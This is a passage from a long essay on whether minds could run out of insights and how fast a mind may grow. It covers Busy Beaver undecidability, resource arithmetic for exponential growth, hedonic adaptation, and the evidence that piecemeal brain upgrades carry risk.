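Yudkowsky's claim that people could learn the champions needs a qualification, because someone could find the right answer without knowing it was right. With unlimited time, she could run all the six-state machines side by side and write down the longest run so far that had ended. After some finite time the entry would be correct and would never change again, but she couldn't tell from the runs alone that this had happened. She would also need a proof that every machine still running will run forever.

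Proofs also have limits. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is enough for almost all ordinary mathematics. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* describes a 215-state machine, published in October 2026, that searches for a contradiction in ZF and halts if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, but ZF can't prove this, because Kurt Gödel showed that such a system can't prove its own consistency. So ZF can't determine BB(215). The first machine that researchers showed to be beyond ZF, in May 2016, had 7,910 states. In *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, Aaronson offers a hunch that ZF might fail as early as seven, eight or nine states.

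A mathematician can prove more Busy Beaver values by adding stronger axioms, but any fixed method of proof can establish only finitely many. Suppose a method could prove infinitely many and never made a mistake. To find out whether a machine with m states halts, we could wait until the method proved the value of BB(n) for some n at least as large as m, then run the machine for BB(n) steps. If it was still running, it would never halt. This would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

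Suppose that a mind works like a computer program, never asserts a falsehood and takes in nothing new from outside. However long it lives, it will settle only finitely many Busy Beaver values. Becoming more intelligent doesn't remove this limit, because a program that rewrites itself is still, together with its rewriting rules, a single program. A larger mind may settle more values, but still only finitely many. So an endless supply of truths doesn't guarantee any particular mind an endless supply of insights.

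#### Are they interesting?

The champions are also less varied than the argument requires. In a comment on Aaronson's post, the Busy Beaver researcher Shawn Ligocki points out that the five-state champion and three successive six-state record holders share one basic plan. Each computes a fast-growing function, tests the remainder of the result, and either halts or repeats. The five-state champion uses multiplication, a later machine uses exponentiation, and the newest uses towers of exponents. The two newest also use a new trick with binary counters, but someone who understands the shared plan understands much of why all four run so long.

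The machines that never halt are more varied. Blanchard and colleagues compare them to deep-sea life that people find only by exploring. Some encode famous problems. One 25-state machine halts only if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes, which would disprove Goldbach's conjecture. Determining BB(25) would therefore require settling the conjecture.

A mind can also learn something about a machine without solving it. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Cambridge built an AI system that found and proved compact rules for eleven six-state machines, according to *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026). Each rule covers many steps at once, but nobody yet knows whether the machines halt.

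In 2008, one of Yudkowsky's commenters asked what use it would be to solve BB(254). By coincidence, one of the machines that set a record in October 2026 has 254 states, so nobody can solve BB(254) from the ZF axioms. The commenter's doubt still deserves an answer, because by Schmidhuber's measure of compression progress, a series that no rule can summarise may be no more interesting than coin tosses. The Busy Beaver argument therefore doesn't show that deep insights never run out. It does rule out the worry that a sufficiently clever mind would find one master method and see every problem as the same, since no such method exists even for machines whose rules fit on a postcard.

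### Could a human understand anything that can be understood?

Yudkowsky thinks some insights need a brain of sufficient size and design, and that no brain is large enough for all of them. He notes that Egan seems to believe the opposite. In an interview, Egan compared minds to computers, saying that his 1988 Amiga could do any calculation his 2008 iMac could if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. The physicist David Deutsch defends a similar view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), which describes people as universal explainers. Because a human brain can in principle carry out any computation, he thinks another mind could surpass it only in speed and memory, and people can add to both.

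In the toy model, this view makes a equal to zero, so every mind has the same Fun Space and a more intelligent one gets through it sooner. If Egan and Deutsch are right, people don't need to become more intelligent to find new things to learn. A human will never run out if the supply is infinite, and if it is finite, a human who becomes more intelligent will run out sooner.

But carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky imagines a woman named Carol who performs, one symbol at a time, the operations of a Turing machine that implements a superintelligence having fun. Carol is soon bored. She can run any program and follows every step of this one, but she has no idea what the superintelligence is thinking about.

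Deutsch could reply that Carol lacks an explanation, and that a good one would break the superintelligence's thoughts into parts she could grasp. People can hold only a few items in mind at once, but they get around this by writing things down and treating a familiar group of ideas as one idea. The question is then whether every deep idea can be divided this way. Some might depend on fifty parts that make sense only when seen together. Nobody has found an example, and it is hard to see how a human could recognise one.

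A recent claim in mathematics comes close to a test. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers, by working with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Geek News Central's *The Unreadable Proof #1888* (2026), a podcast relaying a report in *Science*, puts the proof at about 17 million lines of code for a proof assistant and a written version at more than 250,000 pages. According to Portfolio.hu's *Történelmi pillanat* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT said he had run the check on his own computer and had seen at least three other mathematicians confirm it, but that the field would need years to study the proof.

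Reading 250,000 pages at twenty pages a day takes thirty-four years. Deutsch sees this as a shortage of time. A critic could say that a reader who forgets the first volume before reaching the last has never understood the proof as a whole. But a shorter and clearer proof may exist, so the length of this one is weaker evidence of a limit on understanding than it seems.

The two views also differ less in practice than they seem to. A person who followed Deutsch's advice and added enough memory and speed to hold the whole proof in mind would have become much more intelligent by any ordinary standard, even though Deutsch would describe her as the same kind of mind with better equipment.

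### Copied insights and a contented carver

Other people can also use up a person's Fun Space. One commenter expected that minds would eventually copy insights directly from one another. An insight would then be fun only if nobody had had it before, because learning it the slow way would feel like a pretence. In the toy model, a supply of insights that would last one mind a thousand years would last eight billion such minds about four seconds.

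That figure assumes that a discovery is worthless to everyone except the discoverer, but people now enjoy working out things that others have already discovered. Millions have solved the Rubik's Cube, and another commenter still remembers working it out as the highlight of seventh grade, though he could have looked up the answer. Copying would reduce the pleasure of being first, which for some scientists is most of the pleasure, but it wouldn't stop people from enjoying the work of understanding. Copied insights might also take effort to absorb, since an idea that fits into one person's memories may not fit into another's.

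Peer poses a harder problem for anyone who wants to base a minimum growth rate on boredom, because he has altered himself to love what he does. Several readers of *Complex Novelty* saw nothing wrong with that, and one mentioned a mathematics professor who has made many bows and still enjoys it. But the professor has kept his mathematics and presumably the rest of his life, while Peer has lost interest in everything but table legs. Like Elina Makropulos's case, his raises the question of whether contentment is enough for a good life. A mind that can edit its own tastes, as Peer can, also need never feel any pressure to grow, so any reason it has to become more intelligent must come from something other than boredom.

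### The weight of memory

The reason Yudkowsky gives for the lower limit is the difficulty of integrating everything a mind learns. He asks whether every lesson from human history, with duplicates removed, would fit into one brain without the mind falling apart under unrelated associations. Peer avoids this problem by letting go of his earlier lives, so when he carves table legs he retains little of the man who once understood consciousness.

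A second toy model puts a size on the lower limit for someone who wants to keep her past. Suppose that a human mind can keep a hundred years of experience properly connected, that twice the intelligence can manage two hundred, and so on in proportion. A woman who gathers experience at a steady pace then needs ten times her original intelligence by the age of a thousand. At age t she has to grow at a yearly rate of at least

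$$r_{\text{floor}} = \frac{1}{t}$$

which is 1 per cent at a hundred and 0.1 per cent at a thousand. The rate falls because each new year adds a smaller share to what she already remembers. But a more intelligent person might also do more with each year. If experience accumulates in proportion to intelligence, the rate stays at 1 per cent and her intelligence has to double about every seventy years.

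Research on memory gives some support to the assumption that accumulated experience burdens a mind. In 1974 the psychologist John Anderson had people memorise sentences that placed characters in various locations. The more facts they had learned about a character, the longer they took to recognise any one of them. For their 2014 paper "The Myth of Cognitive Decline", Michael Ramscar and colleagues trained computer models of learning on increasing amounts of text, to imitate people who had been reading for longer. On several tests of words and memory, the models with more experience reproduced patterns that psychologists usually attribute to ageing brains.

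Tests of word pairs show how this could work. Older adults do relatively badly at learning that "cabbage" goes with "pen", but much better with "baby" and "cries". Ramscar and colleagues argued that older adults have learned from a lifetime of language that cabbages have nothing to do with pens, and that this knowledge makes the new pair harder to learn. On this account, part of what looks like decline is a result of knowing more.

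Much of the evidence on ageing suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Timothy Salthouse reported in 2009 that some abilities, including speed on tests that require little knowledge, begin to decline in healthy, educated people in their twenties and thirties. Brains also lose volume with age. Among people of the same age, those with larger vocabularies tend to do better on memory tests, although general ability may explain both. The models of Ramscar and colleagues show that experience could produce some of the slowing, but they don't measure how much of the slowing in real people comes from experience.

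For an immortal whose body doesn't age, only the part due to experience matters, and it could become severe over ten thousand years even if it is slight over eighty. But she might be able to reduce it without becoming more intelligent. In 1978 Edward Smith, Nancy Adams and Dennis Schorr found that extra facts about a person slowed people down much less when the facts fitted into one story, such as the christening of a ship. Lynne Reder and Anderson later found that the benefit depended on the test. A theme helped people judge whether a statement fitted what they knew, but they were still slowed when they had to pick out the exact fact from others on the same theme.

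These experiments support Yudkowsky's idea that connecting memories makes a large store of them easier to use. They also show that ordinary people can make these connections with the minds they already have. His argument also requires this ability to have a limit, and human lives have been too short to show where that limit would be.

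## A mind that improves by two per cent a year: how long can growth last?

A mind whose life improves by two per cent a year becomes twice as well off about every thirty-five years. This growth is modest for a few centuries. But if improvement requires a larger brain, and the brain has to keep growing by a fixed percentage each year, then after roughly 15,000 years the mind will need more matter than it could have reached even at the speed of light.

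Yudkowsky did the first version of this calculation in *Continuous Improvement*, published on 11 January 2009. A later forum post, *[SEQ RERUN] Continuous Improvement*, reprints a summary of his conclusion. How long a mind can live depends on how fast its life must improve to go well, and on how much each addition to its brain improves that life.

### Why a mind might need percentage gains

People get used to good things, so a new sports car is thrilling for a month and then feels ordinary. Psychologists call this the hedonic treadmill, because a person keeps moving but her happiness stays where it was. In 1978 Philip Brickman and colleagues asked lottery winners, people paralysed in accidents and a comparison group to rate their happiness from 0 to 5. The winners averaged 4.0, the comparison group 3.8 and the accident victims 3.0. Yudkowsky attributes the treadmill to evolution, because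 an animal that stayed satisfied with what it had would rarely leave the most offspring.

The hedonic treadmill is weaker than that small study suggested. In 2020 Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini reported that Swedes who had won large lottery prizes remained more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, though the effect on their day-to-day happiness was smaller and less certain.

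A mind that could edit itself might remove the hedonic treadmill. Yudkowsky hesitates to do this because good events may feel good partly by contrast with worse ones, and because removing adaptation seems close to removing boredom. One of his commenters thought adaptation and boredom were different. Someone who reads the same book every day gets bored, while someone who gets a new book every day and no longer feels pleased about it has adapted. On this view, a person could switch off adaptation and still want new books.

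Yudkowsky's position seems inconsistent. At the end of the essay, he says he would without a qualm delete the hedonic set point, a largely inherited level of happiness to which people tend to return. But returning to a set point is much of what adaptation does. If people may delete the set point, it is not clear why they should keep adaptation and then use up galaxies to stay ahead of it.

His second reason is Weber's law, which holds that the smallest difference people notice is proportional to what is already there. Someone who can just tell 102 grams from 100 needs about 1,020 to notice a difference from 1,000. If people judge their lives in the same way, a woman whose life becomes ten times as good needs an improvement ten times as large to notice it. However, Weber's law gives only the size of a noticeable step, not a reason to take one every year. If she were content with a two per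 cent improvement each decade, the same resources would last her ten times as long.

Another commenter proposed turning a pleasure down too slowly for anyone to notice and then turning it up in one step, so that a person could enjoy repeated improvements with no overall gain. That might work for the volume of a stereo, but with intelligence it would mean making someone gradually less intelligent so that they could enjoy recovering, which few people would call living well.

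The third reason is the weight of memory, which requires percentage growth if larger brains form larger memories. This reason would still apply to someone who had switched off adaptation, so it is the best basis of the three for a theory of how fast intelligence should rise.

None of these reasons yields the figure of two per cent. Yudkowsky seems to have taken it from the economist Robin Hanson's argument about investment.

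### The arithmetic

Let R be the resources a mind uses, measured in atoms, and suppose the value of its life grows as a power of them, so that

$$V = cR^k$$

where c is a constant. With k = 3, a brain twice the size gives a life eight times as good. If value must rise by a fraction g each year, resources must rise by a smaller factor,

$$R_t = R_0(1+g)^{t/k}$$

Growth has to stop when $R_t$ reaches the most that the mind can ever get, $R_{\max}$. Solving for the time at which that happens gives

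$$T = \frac{k\,\ln(R_{\max}/R_0)}{\ln(1+g)}$$

With g = 2 per cent and k = 3, resources grow tenfold about every 350 years. The observable universe contains around $10^{80}$ atoms, and eighty tenfold increases take about 28,000 years, the lifespan Yudkowsky gives.

A mind would have room for eighty tenfold increases only if it started as a single atom. Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, puts the number of atoms in a human body at $10^{28}$. The brain is about a fiftieth of the body's weight, so it already contains around $10^{26}$ atoms. That leaves fifty-four tenfold increases and a lifespan of about 19,000 years.

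The mind would also have to reach all this matter. The observable universe is tens of billions of light years across, and nothing can travel further than 19,000 light years in 19,000 years. Vinding (2020), in *The future of growth*, quotes Hanson's estimates of $10^{57}$ atoms in the solar system and $10^{70}$ in our galaxy, which holds most of the mass within a million light years. The solar system would be enough for about 10,800 years, after which the mind would need matter from other stars. *Rationalists don’t care about the future*, a forum post, treats the galaxy as a flat disc and assumes that expansion through it starts at the centre. On the same assumptions, with a disc 100,000 light years across and probes that left at light speed in the first year, the mind would need more matter than it could reach after about 15,000 years.

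By then it would hardly be one mind. A signal would take 30,000 years to cross it, twice as long as it had lived, so its opposite sides could never have exchanged a thought. To keep all its parts in communication, the mind would have to stop expanding much earlier or pack its matter more tightly.

Minds on fast hardware would reach the limit after fewer years of experience. Suppose a mind experienced a thousand years in each calendar year and wanted to improve by two per cent in every year it experienced. After 11,000 years of experience, only eleven calendar years would have passed, so it could have reached only the nearest few stars.

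The table gives the lifespan for other values of g and k, using the same disc and starting from one human brain.

| | g = 2% a year | g = 1% a year | g = 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 (value in proportion to size) | 4,900 years | 9,900 years | 101,000 years |
| k = 3 | 15,000 years | 30,000 years | 304,000 years |
| k = 10 | 51,000 years | 102,000 years | 1,000,000 years |

Estimates of how much matter there is have little effect on how long growth can last. If the galaxy held ten times as many atoms, a mind with g = 2 per cent and k = 3 could keep growing for about 350 more years. Halving its rate of improvement would double the total time it could keep growing.

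### Fixed gains, and sharing with other people

A mind that grows by a fixed amount each year avoids the problem almost entirely. If it adds matter equal to two per cent of its original brain each year, then after 15,000 years it is 301 times its starting size, and the solar system alone could supply it for about $10^{32}$ years. Other physical limits would end its life first. However, its growth becomes less and less noticeable. In year 10,000 the mind is 201 times its original size and needs two centuries to become two per cent larger, compared with one year at the start.

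Other people also need matter. If N minds share it equally, each loses

$$\frac{k\,\ln N}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years. Sharing the galaxy among eight billion people, with g = 2 per cent and k = 3, costs each of them about 3,500 years. Yudkowsky drew the same lesson, that with exponential growth ten times fewer people buys each of them only another 350 years.

Population growth shortens the time available far more than population size does. If those eight billion also increased by one per cent a year, they would outgrow the reachable galaxy after about 4,450 years instead of 11,400. Yudkowsky thought that minds could still have children if both brains and population grew only linearly, because the total would then grow as the square of time, while the volume a civilisation can reach grows as the cube. One reader objected that under current physics the information that fits into a sphere increases only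 with its surface area, since anything denser collapses into a black hole. That area also grows as the square of time, so linear growth in brains and population would just stay within this limit too. Another reader worked out a scheme in which everyone could have an unlimited number of children within the same limit, provided that the extra ones came at longer and longer intervals.

### How much value can an atom hold?

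Everything so far assumes that value grows as a fixed power of resources. If value instead grew exponentially, doubling with each addition of one original brain's worth of matter, then two per cent a year would require one extra brain's worth every thirty-five years. After 15,000 years the mind would be about 430 times its original size, compared with about $10^{43}$ times under the power law with k = 3.

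Yudkowsky guessed in 2002 that the number of good insights grows exponentially with a brain's size, but by 2009 he claimed only that it grows faster than the brain's size and no faster than exponentially. Within that range, growth at two per cent a year could last fifteen thousand years or practically forever. The calculation therefore shows that the answer depends heavily on how insights increase with brain size, but it doesn't establish how they do.

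*A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* quotes Hanson's argument that money invested at two per cent a year for 12,000 years grows by a factor of a googol, or $10^{100}$. Yudkowsky pointed out that the observable universe does not contain a googol atoms. Hanson replied, "I know of no law limiting economic value per atom."

Hanson did not think that value per atom could grow forever, though. Eight months after *Continuous Improvement*, he argued in *Limits to growth* (2009) that growth could not continue at its present rate for ten thousand years. A world economy that doubles every fifteen years would grow by a factor of $10^{200}$ in that time. Even if it used all the matter within a million light years, each atom would have to support the equivalent of $10^{140}$ people at today's standard of living, or one person living $10^{140}$ times as well.

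To show how strange the second possibility is, he imagined a person at subsistence level whose well-being rises with the square root of her living standard. She can either take today's average living standard, twenty times higher, or roll sixty-nine ten-sided dice and receive the $10^{140}$ life only if every one shows a 1. She should roll the dice, because a one in $10^{69}$ chance of gaining $10^{70}$ units of well-being is worth about ten units, while the certain offer would gain her about three and a half.

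The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2009) that economics is about value, not matter, and asked why growth couldn't continue forever in simulations. In Econlib's *Robin's Atoms* (2009), he imagined a universe containing one person and a virtual reality machine in which that person is a god. But being a god in a simulation is a single, very large improvement, and growth requires another improvement the following year. A gamer who commented on Hanson's Overcoming Bias post similarly said from experience that repeatedly doubling the number of planets in a game would soon stop making it more fun.

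Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, tried to make the most generous assumptions he could. He supposed that the best second of somebody's life was worth as much as a year of the whole world's output, and that every atom in the galaxy was a person living a year of such seconds. Growth of two per cent a year would reach that level in 9,150 years. For it to continue for another 1,200 years, each person's year would have to become twenty billion times better. He accepts that this is conceivable but sees no reason to expect it. He thinks that if people ever understood what they value well enough to improve on such a year, they would probably arrange matter in the best possible way and get close to the limit quickly.

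These doubts also apply to Yudkowsky's calculation, which looks cautious because it ends growth when the atoms run out. With k = 3, a mind that had improved by two per cent a year for 15,000 years would be $10^{129}$ times as well off as a human. Its brain would be $10^{43}$ times as large, so each atom would contribute $10^{86}$ times as much value as an atom in a human brain. Anyone who finds that absurd should expect growth to stop long before the galaxy's atoms run out.

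Yudkowsky considers a shortcut in which the brain stores its pleasure as a number and keeps increasing it. The standard 64-bit computer format goes up to about $10^{308}$, enough for nearly 7,500 years of improvement at ten per cent a year. He doesn't know whether a larger number would feel any better. If it did, the result would be a form of wireheading.

He also accepts that he may be wrong about physics, and hopes "like hell" that true immortality is possible. If it isn't, he finds the end less frightening than it sounds. He wants to live one more day and expects to want the same tomorrow. He cannot imagine a version of himself the size of a galaxy, let alone what it would mind losing.

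### Does a growing life become less interesting?

Physical limits matter only if a mind still has something worth growing for. In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) supposes that people have built superintelligent machines safely and used them well, so that human work is no longer needed, and asks what would be left to live for. Bayesian Investor's review, also titled *Deep Utopia* (2024), notes how many pages Bostrom gives to whether very long lives and huge populations would use up what is interesting.

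Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* quotes Bostrom's suggestion that Shakespeare might stop being interesting after some decades, while a cup of tea stays as good as ever. Fischer would agree that the tea stays good. But tea was never very interesting, so a life could stay pleasant long after it had stopped being interesting.

Mental growth starts to slow before school, if we measure it by how much each discovery changes a person's world. In their first few years, children discover that objects still exist when nobody can see them, that sounds can mean things, and that other people have minds of their own. It is hard to name anything an adult learns at forty that changes her world as much. Vocabulary growth also slows. A typical child speaks about 50 words at eighteen months and about 300 at two years. Marc Brysbaert and colleagues estimated in 2016 that an average American knows 42,000 words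 at twenty and 48,000 at sixty, which is growth of about 0.3 per cent a year.

Nobody sustains a toddler's proportional rate of growth past the age of three, yet adults evidently live well. Their vocabulary, at least, grows by much less than two per cent a year. This counts against a high minimum rate for a good life, although being content with 0.3 per cent a year for forty years doesn't show that anyone would be content with it for four thousand.

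Early discoveries may also matter less than their size suggests. A toddler can't appreciate what she has found out and won't remember finding it. An adult who comes to understand why her parents divorced has learned something smaller, but she can connect it with thirty years of her life. And if greater intelligence gave a mind a new sense, or let it hold fifty ideas together instead of five, it might again make discoveries that change everything else it knows, as it did in childhood. Whether a growing mind loses interest over time therefore depends on whether growth brings new kinds of understanding or only more of the same kind.

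Some readers reject the idea of a solved world. One reviewer argues that every idea combines earlier ideas, so the number of possible ideas grows exponentially and nobody will ever finish exploring them. That may be true, but, as with the Rubik's Cube, we might learn nothing new from most of the combinations. Calum Chace finds it implausible that the problems will ever run out, since solving one has always revealed several more. He prefers what the writer Kevin Kelly calls a protopia, in which everything is very good and gets slightly better each day. The same arithmetic applies to a protopia. If "slightly better" means a fixed percentage, the improvement will end in thousands of years unless value grows exponentially with resources, but if it means a fixed amount, the improvement can continue for as long as there is energy.

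### Knowledge without study

In Bostrom's utopia, people would not need to learn. Matthew Hammerton's (2024) review of the book, also titled *Deep Utopia*, describes AI-directed brain editing that would give a person new knowledge and skills without study, and nanobots that would exercise her body while she sleeps. Bostrom devotes a five-page handout to whether the brain editing could work.

If it could, a person might go through centuries of growth in an afternoon. By Schmidhuber's measure, compression progress is the same whether she finds a pattern herself or a machine writes it into her brain. A woman who had all of mathematics installed in one day would make more progress that day than in the rest of her life, and would have nothing left to find out about it. If finding out is part of what makes learning good, the measure leaves that part out.

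One reader of the book was sure he would go on studying for fun, because he values studying as well as knowing. Another already uses AI to explain things and do tedious calculations, and would gladly use it more, but he could not say where such shortcuts should stop before the knowledge is put straight into his head. Each shortcut removes something dull, but enough of them would leave nothing to do.

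Bostrom replies that machines could set people engaging tasks suited to their enhanced abilities, which he calls artificial purpose. Hammerton thinks that this would fully satisfy some people, but that others would still ask what the effort was for. He also wants an account of how to weigh rich experiences against lost meaning, which the book doesn't provide. A theory of the right speed of growth needs that account too, because growing slowly means giving up years of greater ability for the experience of getting there.

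### Does slower growth spread the good out?

The lifespan formula implies that, with k = 3 and one galaxy, a mind's life can become at most $10^{132}$ times as good as it was at the start. The rate of improvement affects how many years this takes, but not the limit.

If what matters is how good each year is, the mind should improve quickly, so that it spends more years at its highest level of intelligence. If the value lies in the experience of improving, speed makes no difference to the total as long as a two per cent gain is exactly twice as enjoyable as a one per cent gain. But it may be less than twice as enjoyable, in which case slower growth gives a larger total. For example, if enjoyment is proportional to the square root of the year's gain, halving the rate reduces each year's enjoyment by 29 per cent but doubles the number of years, so the total rises by about 41 per cent.

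On that last assumption, slower growth always looks better, which can't be right. To live for a billion years on one galaxy's resources, a mind would have to improve by about 0.00003 per cent a year, and its life would get twice as good every 2.3 million years. Weber's law suggests that it wouldn't notice such gradual improvement, although it might if it saved up its gains and took them in rare, large steps. Spreading growth out makes sense only while the steps are large enough to matter to the person.

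Hanson would probably think this is the wrong thing to plan for. In Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, he writes that he is far more interested in what vastly more capable creatures would do than in what someone like him would do in their world. He also doubts that such a world would share Bostrom's values, and notes that Bostrom says little in his book about honour, conquest or having countless descendants, which many past societies prized. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* criticises Bostrom for never considering how non-humans would fare there.

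The two subjects overlap for a mind that grows, because the more capable creature is the same person thousands of years later. By the time she has to choose between growing another two per cent and living longer, she may no longer care about either for the reasons she has now.

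## A brain upgraded one part at a time: what can go wrong, and does slowness help?

A person who wants to become smarter has to change some parts of their brain. Calculations of steady growth treat intelligence as a single quantity that can rise by two per cent a year, but a brain has no such quantity to adjust.

Yudkowsky's essay *Growing Up is Hard*, from January 2009, argues that upgrading a human brain is about as difficult as designing a new intelligent species, or harder, because the designer has to start from an existing brain. Natural selection tested each part of the brain only alongside the other parts as they are. Brains can cope with disturbances that our ancestors often met, such as the death of a single neuron, but nothing guarantees that they can cope with changes no ancestor experienced. Enlarging one region puts its neighbours outside the conditions in which they are known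 to work. The brain has some tolerance for such changes, so the first may do no harm. But it uses up part of that tolerance, so the second change is riskier, and by the sixth there may be none left.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. If every upgrade carried a 1 per cent risk of serious damage, a woman would have an 82 per cent chance of getting through twenty upgrades without it. If the risk started at 1 per cent and rose by one percentage point with each upgrade, her chance would be about 10 per cent.

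Yudkowsky cites psychosis, which drugs, tumours or even lack of sleep can trigger, as evidence that brains tolerate little change. Some of his commenters thought he exaggerated, and one pointed out that natural selection favours modular organs, which is partly why surgeons can transplant kidneys. But a kidney has a simple job and few connections, while a region of the brain constantly exchanges signals with many others.

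### Williams syndrome

Yudkowsky's main example is Williams syndrome, which affects about one baby in 7,500. People with the syndrome are missing one copy of a stretch of 26 to 28 genes on chromosome 7. They are extremely sociable and often talk fluently, but they find shapes and spatial tasks very hard, and their average IQ is between 50 and 60.

Yudkowsky took his explanation from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's book *The Symbolic Species*. Deacon thought that in Williams syndrome the back of the cortex is shrunken while the frontal lobes are close to normal size, so frontal signals that direct attention to people and speech overpower the weaker signals from elsewhere. If Deacon is right, enlarging a healthy person's frontal cortex might cause similar trouble, because it would also make the frontal cortex larger relative to the back.

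The anatomy partly fits. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Williams syndrome from a neurodevelopmental perspective*, report that the whole brain is 10 to 15 per cent smaller than usual, with further reductions towards the back. *Regional Brain Differences in Cortical Thickness, Surface Area and Subcortical Volume* also reports a higher ratio of frontal to posterior volume.

Deacon's mechanism looks weaker. *Preserved search asymmetry in the detection of fearful faces among neutral faces* describes two current explanations of the sociability. One attributes it to the amygdala, a structure involved in fear, and the other to frontal lobes that fail to restrain the wish to approach people, which is nearly the opposite of Deacon's idea. The frontal lobes are not fully spared, since *Decreased Neuron Density and Increased Glia Density in the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports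 abnormal tissue in part of them. Brain scans do support the idea that some signals are too strong and others too weak, but the overactive region is not a frontal one. In *Contrasting neurofunctional correlates of face- and visuospatial-processing in children and adolescents*, children with the syndrome showed unusually high activity in a face-processing region when they looked at faces, and unusually low activity in a parietal region during spatial tasks.

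The strongest evidence against an explanation based on proportions comes from experiments on mice. Chen and colleagues describe mice in which just one gene from this stretch, *Gtf2i*, is missing a working copy. Their brains have no significant anatomical abnormality, yet the mice are unusually sociable, anxious and sensitive to sound.

This result undermines Deacon's explanation but supports Yudkowsky's wider argument, because it shows that a small genetic change can alter how much an animal wants company. People with an extra copy of the whole stretch also tend to have anxiety, attention problems and intellectual disability, so too much of this DNA can do harm as well as too little.

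Dogs are an encouraging exception. They are much friendlier than wolves, probably because of variants in *Gtf2i* and a neighbouring gene, and their brains work well. Selection had thousands of generations to adjust the rest of the dog to these changes. That suggests slow change can succeed where sudden change fails. But selection works across many animals, and those in which a change goes badly leave fewer descendants, while someone who upgrades her own brain has only one to experiment on.

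### Why have people not already evolved the improvement?

Yudkowsky had worried about hidden drawbacks since he was a teenager. In *Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) proposed that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage". The name comes from Daniel Keyes's story "Flowers for Algernon", in which surgery greatly increases the intelligence of a mouse and then a man, and both later lose it. If a simple mutation could make people far cleverer without any drawback, it would probably have spread long ago. Yudkowsky expected the drawback to be a loss of other abilities, and thought it might often be worth accepting.

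In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) developed a similar idea into a test for any proposed enhancement. If the change would be an improvement, why have people not already evolved it? They describe three kinds of satisfactory answer.

Circumstances may have changed since the trait evolved. The brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, which was hard to supply when food was scarce. Today most people in rich countries could easily eat more, so a change that gave them extra mental energy might be worth having.

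People may also want things that natural selection doesn't favour. Contraception is an obvious improvement for someone who wants to choose when to have children, but selection would never have produced it.

Finally, selection may have been unable to produce the improvement. The appendix can become fatally infected, and our ancestors might have been better off without one. But a small appendix gets infected more easily than a large one, so selection could not get rid of it by shrinking it gradually.

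A good answer removes one reason for suspicion but doesn't show that the enhancement is safe. If nobody can think of an answer, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, recommend great caution, because the change may have side effects that are delayed or hard to detect. They mention the "Doogie" mice, which scientists engineered to have better memories but which were also more sensitive to pain.

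The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan criticised the test for assuming that evolution produces optimal designs. Bostrom and colleagues replied that overestimating evolution would only cause false alarms, so an enhancement that passed would be even more likely to be safe. One of Yudkowsky's commenters objected more simply that the argument only rules out easy changes that would have helped hunter-gatherers on the savannah to have more children, a goal few people have today.

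The test is also limited because it applies to only one change at a time. A larger brain at birth, a longer childhood and more mental energy might each pass and still work badly together.

The appendix also shows that small steps are not always the safest. If two brain regions depend on each other, upgrading one this year and the other next year would leave them mismatched for a year. It might be better to change both at once and then wait. Yudkowsky thought that a well-designed AI might upgrade one part while adjusting everything that depends on it, but a person without such help would often not know which parts to adjust.

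### Hanson's reply: change everything in proportion

In a comment under the essay, Hanson said he thought it "pretty obvious" that speeding up every part of the brain equally would avoid the problem, and that adding neurons everywhere in the same proportion probably would too. Natural selection had only a limited number of slow components to work with, so the absence of faster and larger brains is no evidence that they would malfunction.

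Nobody can speed up all the chemistry of a living brain equally, so the first suggestion applies to a brain running as software. Its parts would stay in step with one another but not with the world outside. When somebody claps ten metres away, the sound arrives about 29 milliseconds after the sight. To a mind running a thousand times faster, the gap would seem to last 29 seconds. A brain that learns by linking events close together in time might no longer link these two. A simulated world running at the same speed would solve the problem, though the mind would then be cut off from anyone living at ordinary speed.

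Speeding up every part of the brain equally also does nothing to help a person make sense of a long life. She would have the same mind as before but collect a century of memories in five weeks.

Adding neurons in proportion is hard because larger brains need relatively more wiring. In 2000 Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski compared many mammals and found that a brain with twice as much grey matter typically has about 2.3 times as much white matter, which consists mainly of long nerve fibres. Signals also travel further in a larger brain. Doubling every part would therefore change a person's connections and signal delays, and they would have to decide which proportions to keep.

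On the other hand, human evolution may have worked much as Hanson suggests. In 2009 Frederico Azevedo and colleagues estimated that the human brain has 86 billion neurons, about as many as a primate brain of that size would be expected to have. If they are right, much of the difference between people and other primates could come from scaling up. But this enlargement took millions of years, during which selection could correct whatever went wrong.

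### Small changes that alter what people want

If an upgrade damages memory or speech, the damage is easy to notice, but a change in motives may be harder to spot. Some medical treatments already change people's motives.

Parkinson's disease destroys cells that produce dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to control movement and respond to rewards. Doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine. Researchers have linked these drugs' effect on the brain's reward pathways to compulsive gambling, shopping, eating and sexual behaviour (Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira, 2026, *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson's disease*).

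Daniel Weintraub and colleagues looked for these disorders in 3,090 patients. MDedge reports that 17 per cent of those taking dopamine agonists had at least one, compared with 7 per cent of the others.

| Disorder | Taking dopamine agonists | Not taking them |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |

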